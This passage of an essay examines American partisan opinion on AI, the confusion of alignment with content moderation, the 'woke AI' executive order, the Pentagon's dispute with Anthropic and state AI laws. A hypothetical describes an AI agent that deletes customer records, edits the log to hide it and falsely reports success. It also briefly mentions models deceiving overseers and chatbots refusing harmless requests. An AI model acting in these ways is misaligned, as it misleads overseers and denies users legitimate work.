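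Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50 and 52 per cent from 2023 to 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, this steady total hid the two parties moving in opposite directions. If they have kept moving, Democrats are now clearly the more concerned party. A September 2026 poll suggests that they are, although its question was different. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

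The reversal on government regulation fits the account in which leaders drive opinion, because a Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two polls. But people didn't have to change their minds about AI to change their answer. A Democrat who trusted the Biden administration to regulate AI and distrusts the Trump administration may want the same rules as before. Pew's 2025 analysis has a similar result on foreign regulators. Fifty-four per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36 per cent trusted their own country. Among Republicans, about 33 per cent trusted the European Union and about 54 per cent trusted their own country.

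Party loyalty can affect how people answer even a question of fact. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 17 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats thought the United States was ahead of China in AI. In both parties, more people thought China was ahead.

The change in worry about AI ending humanity is harder to explain, since the question is about the technology and not the people in charge of it. Liberals' worry rose by 19 points, while conservatives' barely changed. If Republican leaders had persuaded their supporters not to worry, conservatives' worry should have fallen. Perhaps the leaders' reassurance only offset the effect of news about AI that would otherwise have alarmed everyone. Or perhaps liberals came to associate AI with Trump and with technology executives they dislike. Two polls three years apart aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

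Not every measure of worry about AI shows a partisan split. In Clearer Thinking's study of what predicts this worry, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. But conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, the subjects that set off the fights in Illinois and Colorado.

### The same voters, with and without Trump's name

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September, helps to explain the uneven pattern because it put different kinds of question to the same people:

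| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 32% | 77% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Not sure about Trump's handling of AI policy | 10% | 36% | 42% |
| Put safety first in AI | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Put innovation first in AI | 10% | 10% | 18% |

The parties are 36 points apart when the question names Trump, but only 7 points apart on safety when it doesn't. Navigator Research also found a small gap, with 63 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans wanting more regulation of AI. People in the two parties may have different rules in mind when they say they want safety and regulation, so an actual bill would probably divide them more than these questions do.

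The poll also suggests that AI has become more partisan for Democrats than for Republicans. Eighty-six per cent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, close to the 95 per cent who disapproved of his performance overall. Almost no Republicans were unsure about his overall performance, but 42 per cent had no view of his record on AI. Republicans were also divided over his priorities, with 42 per cent thinking he put innovation first, 28 per cent thinking he put safety first, and the rest unsure. Those who don't know his position can't take a cue from it, but if more Republicans come to see him as an opponent of safety rules, the share who put safety first themselves may fall from 73 per cent, or some of them may decide that he is wrong about AI.

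### Data centres and AI at work

Data centres have become a prominent issue, but public opinion on them does not split neatly by party. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026, while support fell from 33 to 27 per cent. In September, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute found that Americans had become more concerned about the environmental effects of AI over the past year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes this as a rare point of agreement between the parties.

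One likely reason is that noise and higher electricity bills affect people near data centres whichever party they support, and they can judge these effects without help from a politician. Cues from national politicians may also be weaker on this issue, because the Trump administration has said it would leave some decisions about data centres to the states.

Education divides opinion on data centres more visibly. In Emerson's July poll, 79 per cent of people with postgraduate degrees opposed them, compared with 37 per cent of people whose education ended with high school. The gap had grown from 24 points to 42 since December. American graduates lean Democratic, so this could become a party gap if candidates start to campaign on data centres, even though party didn't produce it.

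Using Gallup's surveys of workers, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared people with the same level of education, and it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry. Democrats are more likely to have jobs in which AI is useful, and there is little sign that Republicans avoid it for political reasons.

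Supporters of different parties may be starting to disagree about the risk of losing work to AI. Through 2025 their answers were statistically indistinguishable, but by early 2026 they were 4.2 percentage points apart, and education and occupation did not account for the difference. The gap is small and comes from a single quarter, so it may not last. If it does, it would suggest that party is starting to affect what people expect from AI before it affects whether they use it.

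### Neither party owns the issue

Voters often think one party handles an issue better, as many Americans think Republicans do on crime and Democrats do on health care. Political scientists call this issue ownership. No party has it on AI. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), a July survey, 22 per cent of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23 per cent with the Republicans, and 51 per cent with neither. Among the 11 other issues Pew asked about, the share choosing "neither" was highest on the budget deficit, at 33 per cent, and was 21 per cent on immigration.

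People who agree with neither party on AI may reject both positions or not know what they are. Polls give very different impressions depending on whether respondents can choose neither. Navigator Research found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 25 per cent trusted the Republicans more, while a majority trusted neither or were unsure. In April 2026, 51 per cent of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent chose Republicans, which left only 3 per cent for any other answer. Many of the voters who chose a party in the Fox News poll probably have no strong view.

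This may be why three polls in September 2026 seemed to contradict each other. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll published on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. By 29 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had found that independents sided with the Democrats on AI. The three pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't establish a trend towards the Democrats, though that month's warnings about extinction might have moved voters in that direction.

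Quinnipiac also found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. A party that took up the subject could therefore gain support, particularly among the half of Americans who agree with neither side. But it would also send a cue to the other party's supporters, some of whom might then turn against rules they had favoured.

### Left and right in seven countries

The American split may not exist elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The regulations varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national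 or international.

Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety first than one that put innovation first. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to the kind of regulation they chose, and neither ideology nor trust in government predicted general support for regulating AI.

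These results combine all seven countries, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample. If left-wing and right-wing Americans differed by 0.7 points on the seven-point scale of support for regulation, and there was no difference in the other countries, the combined gap would be only about 0.1 points, which is easy to miss. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China and in Germany, so combining the countries could hide a real division within each one.

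The study's questions were also mainly about the content of regulation, and Democrats and Republicans have not moved far apart on that either. The sharpest American disagreements are about the present government, AI companies and the danger of extinction. To find out whether other countries have similar disagreements, pollsters would have to ask supporters of governing and opposition parties there how much they trust their own government with AI, and ask again after a change of government.

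## How alignment came to be confused with content moderation

Claim 2, that AI gets drawn into existing partisan disputes, also applies to the technical work of making AI safe. Few people have read about alignment, but many have had a chatbot refuse a harmless request, and some have concluded that the purpose of alignment is to produce such refusals. The confusion begins with how companies train their models.

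### One method, three purposes

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. It can then answer questions, but it may also be obscene or ignore what the user asked. The Gradient's 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes how developers train it further. They collect pairs of answers to the same request and have a rater choose the better one in each pair. They then train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and adjust the first model so that the preference model scores its answers highly. OpenAI used human raters for ChatGPT. For Claude, Anthropic had an AI system compare answers using written principles. Both companies wanted answers that were helpful, harmless and honest.

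A standard preference model gives each answer a score, $r$, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that raters will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. B's score falls whether raters reject it because it ignored the instructions, explained how to make a poison or was rude, and the score doesn't record which reason applied. Some developers keep separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the harmlessness score still covers both the poison and the rudeness.

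The same method is therefore used to make models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and avoid giving offence. Users don't notice all three equally. When a model follows an instruction well, people tend to think it is clever, and very few people ever ask how to make a poison. But anyone can run into a prim refusal and easily share a screenshot of it.

### A joke, a pathogen and a hidden error

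Suppose a company has trained an assistant this way, and three people use it on the same afternoon.

In the first case, a user asks for a crude joke about a senator, and the assistant declines. The refusal is content moderation. Only the company's reputation is at stake, and another company could reasonably choose differently.

The second asks for a protocol for making a pathogen more contagious, and the danger is misuse. An assistant that complied would be doing what its user wanted, so obedience to the user doesn't prevent the harm. The developer has to train the assistant to refuse, and can add other safeguards, such as filters or checks on who gets access.

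The third asks the assistant to repair some billing software as an agent, which means carrying out a long task on its own. The repair deletes customer records, and the agent edits the log to hide the loss and reports that everything works. This is a failure of alignment because neither the company nor the user wanted the agent to do that.

Ratings may even encourage the third kind of failure, because a rater who sees only the final report will probably prefer "all tests passed" to an admission that records are missing. The Gradient similarly criticises these techniques for producing a chatbot that "sounds good" without changing its underlying capabilities.

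Allowing the joke need not affect the other two cases, so it is consistent to be sick of prim chatbots and want more alignment research.

### Christiano's warning and Casper's reply

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, a former leader of OpenAI's alignment team, published a warning about a backlash against alignment. He approved of testing alignment methods on existing products, but feared that if companies used those methods to build "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", people frustrated by those systems would turn against alignment itself. He thought this could do serious damage because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10 to 20 per cent.

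In Christiano's view, alignment leaves most political choices open. A developer that can control its model can decide whether the model writes erotica or comments on elections. Other developers can decide differently, customers can pick the model they like, and legislators can set limits. The one decision he wanted to press on every developer was not to build systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

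Casper agreed with the warning but rejected any suggestion that work on existential risk is separate from work on present uses of AI. Safe self-driving cars need ways to detect unusual situations, and researchers could adapt those methods for more dangerous systems. Laws against discriminatory software would create procedures that might later stop the release of a risky system. He also expected the safety community's neglect of present problems to cause a bigger backlash. A reader disagreed, writing that the engineers who build AI regard many critics of present harms as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so people worried about extinction should keep their distance from those critics.

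In American politics, Christiano's prediction has held up better than Casper's, because the most prominent official complaint has been about "woke" chatbots. But Casper's argument about shared methods and institutions doesn't depend on who was right about the backlash.

### Three meanings of one word

AI researchers helped cause the confusion. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to work from around 2016 on the dangers of very advanced systems. Others then adopted it for more ordinary problems. In 2022, when OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they wrote that models which gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers were "not aligned with their users", a standard by which a rude answer is an alignment failure.

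Jha and colleagues separate three meanings. The examples are invented:

| Meaning | A system is misaligned if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | It falls short of what people want it to do | It invents a court case in a legal summary |
| Social judiciousness | Its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society | Its slanted answers shift public opinion |
| Takeover avoidance | It works towards undesirable effects in the real world | It hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

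Complaints about "woke" chatbots belong in the second row, along with complaints that AI systems reproduce racism. The two camps disagree about which trends are harmful, but both judge a system by its effect on society. Christiano defines alignment as getting a system to try to do what its designer wants. This excludes the second row, because a model that spreads its designer's politics as the designer intended would count as aligned.

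The goals can also conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But researchers who fear an AI takeover may object to making models more competent in this way without other precautions, because a more capable model could also be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues want researchers to tell policymakers which meaning of "alignment" they have in mind.

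Grietzer (2024) counts six problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", and doubts that the technical part can be separated from the political part as neatly as Christiano hoped. Any training method may make some values easier to teach a model than others, so the choice of method would partly determine whose values a model can have.

### Gemini and Grok

In February 2024, users discovered that Google's Gemini would draw people of several races in Nazi-era German uniforms, and that it often refused to draw white people. Many conservatives saw this as proof of Google's politics. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had overlooked requests where this was plainly wrong. It said it had also made the model more cautious than it intended.

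Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in the opposite direction in July 2025, when it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI apologised and removed the new instructions it blamed, which had told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

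Both companies were making decisions about speech, Google about what Gemini could draw and xAI about what Grok could post. Neither decision dealt with weapons or loss of control. But if the companies' explanations are true, these were also small alignment failures, because each company adjusted how its system handled sensitive subjects and got behaviour it hadn't intended. This gives Grietzer some support, since changing how a model treats such subjects was a technical problem as well as a political choice.

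### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both set up government AI safety institutes after concern about the technology grew in 2023. In February 2025, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had for too long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

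Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the safety work. The American centre was still supposed to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Within months, the British institute launched a fund for alignment research.

Their reasons differed. The British government treated speech as outside the institute's job. Lutnick associated the old approach with censorship, even though the American institute mainly worked on testing and standards for advanced models. That association comes close to the confusion Christiano had feared.

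### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. According to Axios (2025), he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Any supporter could understand this party cue without knowing how a model works.

The White House order *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and indicates uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. A neutral model does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers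 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) gives examples of what Trump objected to. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Another responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order also advises the government to be hesitant to regulate models sold on the private market. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* adds that the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

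These rules are about speech, but they overlap with alignment research on honesty, which is one of its central aims. A model trained to admit uncertainty might be less likely to hide an error. However, the order tests honesty in answers to factual questions, and an agent could pass that test and still falsify a log. According to Fetaverse's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". People who warn of extinction would use that phrase for a different threat.

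Although the administration rejected the politics, it still supported the technical work. On the same day, it published an AI action plan that called for more research on how to understand and control AI systems.

The order then became contract language. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October 2026 that compliance was mandatory, and gave them templates for asking vendors to document compliance. Buyers can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

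The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, softened its draft AI clause somewhat. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft. One complaint was about the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factually.

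The same clause lets the government test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes a model's answers more biased or weakens its safety guardrails. A buyer has good reason to want to know about both, but the clause requires the same notice whether a chatbot has become preachy or has started to help with nerve agents, without ranking one above the other.

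### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the word "woke" came up in a dispute that had almost nothing to do with what a chatbot says. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts.

The court described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Alignment training makes the model follow human intentions more reliably. Safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes block it. A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about the usage policy. The Pentagon's version already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The ban was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and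 couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable". He also threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

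The public language was very different. On 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and wrote that the "ideological whims of Big Tech" would never hold American troops hostage. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about draft contract terms, "I think we are very close here."

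The record contains one real case of a chatbot refusing too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin decided the first case on 27 August. MeriTalk reported that she permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts:

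| | District court, August | Appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic's advocacy is protected, but the Pentagon acted because it refused a contract term |
| Security risk | Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk |
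| Anthropic's motives | No evidence that it would sabotage its model | Irrelevant, because no bad motive is needed |

Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough to control weapons, but the appeals court's reasoning could still matter for alignment. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. On this view, any AI company could "manipulate" its model through the same training that makes the model do what the company intends. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

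The government's side can make a serious argument without using the word "woke". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Support for Anthropic did not divide neatly by party either. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) brought together the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

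On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

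### Whose values a model expresses

People who complain about political bias in chatbots have a point, even if they are wrong about what alignment is. A company's choices affect the tone and emphasis of every answer its model gives about abortion or immigration. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites three studies that found a left-wing slant in how models discuss American politics. It also cites research that found gender and racial bias in AI-written news, which is closer to what prominent Democrats complain about.

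The Gradient asks, "Which values? And whose?" Averaging the raters' preferences does not settle this. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer about gun control and 40 per cent prefer another. By the formula above, the first answer scores only about 0.4 higher. But a model trained hard enough to maximise its score will give the first answer almost every time, and the view of the 40 per cent will almost disappear from its answers.

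Christiano's reply, that unhappy customers can go elsewhere, works only if they have alternatives. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models. These companies train them on much of the same text and fear the same scandals, so the models could have similar political leanings without any conspiracy. Better alignment would not solve this, and it would give people who distrust these companies a reason to be wary, because each company would have more exact control over what its model says.

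Letting a government decide has the same drawback, because officials then choose which views count as ideological. Disclosure is a more modest remedy, but it at least gives critics a published rule to argue with. Anthropic has published the principles it uses to train Claude, and the executive order exempts judgements that users can readily see.

### Testing for even-handedness

Companies have also begun to measure political slant. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending its Republican counterpart. Another AI model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether either is a refusal. OpenAI had published a test a month earlier, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from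 neutral to heavily slanted. It checks, among other things, whether the model offers political opinions of its own, covers only one side or echoes the user's anger.

Both tests use AI models as graders, and the graders may have the same slant the tests are meant to detect. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one person wants an essay arguing that tax cuts pay for themselves and another wants the opposite, an even-handed model writes both equally well. But most economists reject the first claim, so a model that answers accurately when asked whether it is true will disappoint one side. The executive order's two principles can conflict in the same way.

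### What a warning of bias does

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people think a chatbot is politically biased. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind without making anything up.

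Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning, along with a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and accurate details about him. Republicans saw him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, while Democrats saw him with Trump and learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

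| What people saw first | Average fall in the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Warning of bias against their party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95 per cent range for the last figure runs from 16 to 40 per cent. The general warning made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was on the other side rather than that it could be wrong. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and 22 per cent of them reversed their view completely, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between people with more and less hostility to the other party.

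This is good evidence that calling a chatbot partisan makes it less believable, even when it is right. But the evidence comes from one short conversation with one model, and ChatGPT still changed many minds. The strongest warning also slightly reduced general trust in chatbots, by a tenth of a standard deviation.

The experiment didn't cover alignment research or safety rules, so it can't show whether complaints about "woke AI" turn people against those too. If the complaints do, the effect on Republican voters has been limited so far, since most of them still put safety first in AI 14 months after Trump signed his order.

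## What public attention does to AI policy

Claim 3 is that inattention and partisanship lead to worse decisions about AI. If so, more attention should help, at least until AI becomes a partisan issue. Political scientists who study other subjects give reasons to expect both this and the opposite. American governments have made enough decisions about AI since 2025 to compare with both views.

### Quiet politics

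Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that companies usually get the rules they want when voters aren't watching. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarises this as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper studied corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Takeover rules are technical and few voters follow them, so legislators lose nothing by deferring to managers. Executive pay is different because large bonuses make people angry, and a politician can win votes by opposing them.

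Suppose a legislator has a million voters, of whom 70 per cent want a safety rule for AI and 30 per cent don't. The industry opposes the rule, and its help is worth 20,000 votes. If 1 per cent of voters will decide their vote on this rule, supporting it gains 7,000 votes and loses 3,000. That net gain of 4,000 is less than the industry can offer, so the legislator does better by siding with the industry. Once more than 5 per cent will decide their vote on the rule, the net gain exceeds 20,000 and the legislator does better by supporting it. But if the extra attention also splits voters evenly along party lines, supporting the rule produces no net gain, however many voters decide on it.

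Mark Smith found a similar pattern in American lobbying. According to American Affairs, he examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, and the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Businesses often unite on subjects that voters also care about, which gives politicians a reason to resist them. Ten years after first making his argument, Culpepper concluded in *Quiet politics in tumultuous times* that quiet politics was "alive and well", even though populism had made politics noisier.

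Neither Culpepper nor Smith studied AI. If their findings apply to it, rules that AI companies want are likely to pass when the public pays little attention and fail when it pays a lot.

### The secret Congress

The newsletter Slow Boring made nearly the opposite case in 2021, arguing that the US Congress passes laws with support from both parties because the public isn't paying attention. Its examples included $35 billion for clean energy research, tougher rules against money laundering and a large bill on water pipes. A vote for an obscure bill doesn't look like a victory for the other party's president, so primary voters don't punish members of Congress for it, as they might if the bill were famous.

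Slow Boring cites work by the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that presidential leadership tends to deepen disagreement between the parties. The president is the most visible member of one party, so when a president's proposal succeeds, that party benefits and the other gains little. This gives the other party a reason to oppose the proposal whatever it contains.

The examples don't prove that obscurity caused the agreement, since water pipes get little coverage partly because they cause little conflict. Congress has also passed large cross-party laws under close public attention. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists three, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, from the two years after the start of the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He says crises are the most common occasion for such cooperation.

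Culpepper explains whose wishes a rule reflects, while Slow Boring explains whether Congress passes a law at all. So attention could make it harder for companies to win favours and also harder for the parties to agree on anything new.

### Haste and symbols

Sudden attention can also produce bad rules. The political scientist Moshe Maor uses the term "policy overreaction" for policies whose burdens on society outweigh their benefits. A standard example is Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which followed a series of dog attacks that newspapers covered heavily. The bill passed all its stages in the House of Commons in one day, and critics have complained ever since that it bans types of dog instead of dealing with careless owners.

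Politicians under public pressure can pass laws that look like action but change little. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued that such symbolic laws calm the public while organised interests keep what they have. A symbolic AI law could therefore be worse than none if people stop asking for an effective one.

### The moratorium on state laws

The clearest test so far is a fight over pre-emption, a national rule that stops states from making their own laws on a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill was more than a thousand pages long and included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. Large AI companies and technology investors wanted such a ban because it would save them from complying with many different laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards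 that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties then objected to the ban, as did 17 Republican governors and many child safety groups. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

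This fits quiet politics well. The ban, which companies wanted, passed when even some of the people who voted for it hadn't noticed it, and failed once people had. But the opposition was weaker than the 99 votes suggest. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after his deal collapsed, because there was no longer any point in defending it. The general public wasn't watching closely. Most of the pressure came from state officials and organised groups, so the attention of a few thousand well-placed people may have been enough.

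Supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up the task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. An order can't cancel a state law, but it can discourage legislators from passing one. After Congress had twice refused pre-emption under public scrutiny, the president pursued part of it without a vote.

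A third attempt offered opponents something in return. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft also required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

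Slow Boring's argument fits this episode, because two members from opposing parties had reached a compromise that ran into trouble as soon as the text was public. Quiet politics also fits if the compromise mainly served companies. The better reading depends on whether the audits were worth more than the state laws they would have replaced.

### Laws on frontier models

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. California's first such bill, in 2024, would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It became one of the most widely discussed AI bills in the world. Elon Musk supported it, most large AI companies and several prominent Democrats opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

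Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law that drew on their report. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines go up to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and other companies opposed it much less strongly than they had the first bill.

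A simple reading of Culpepper suggests that the famous bill should have had the better chance. One explanation for why it didn't is that the bill was little known outside the technology industry, so Newsom had little to fear from voters. The two bills also differed in content, and the second mainly required companies to disclose what several of them already did.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after months of negotiation over amendments. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final version resembled California's law and lowered that maximum fine to $1 million. Legislators passed a strong bill in a public vote, and private bargaining over details that few people follow then weakened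 it, which is much closer to what Culpepper would expect.

Democrats control both states, so neither law needed Republican votes. Slow Boring's argument concerns deals between parties and has little to say about them.

### Campaign money

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million.

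The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in June's Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

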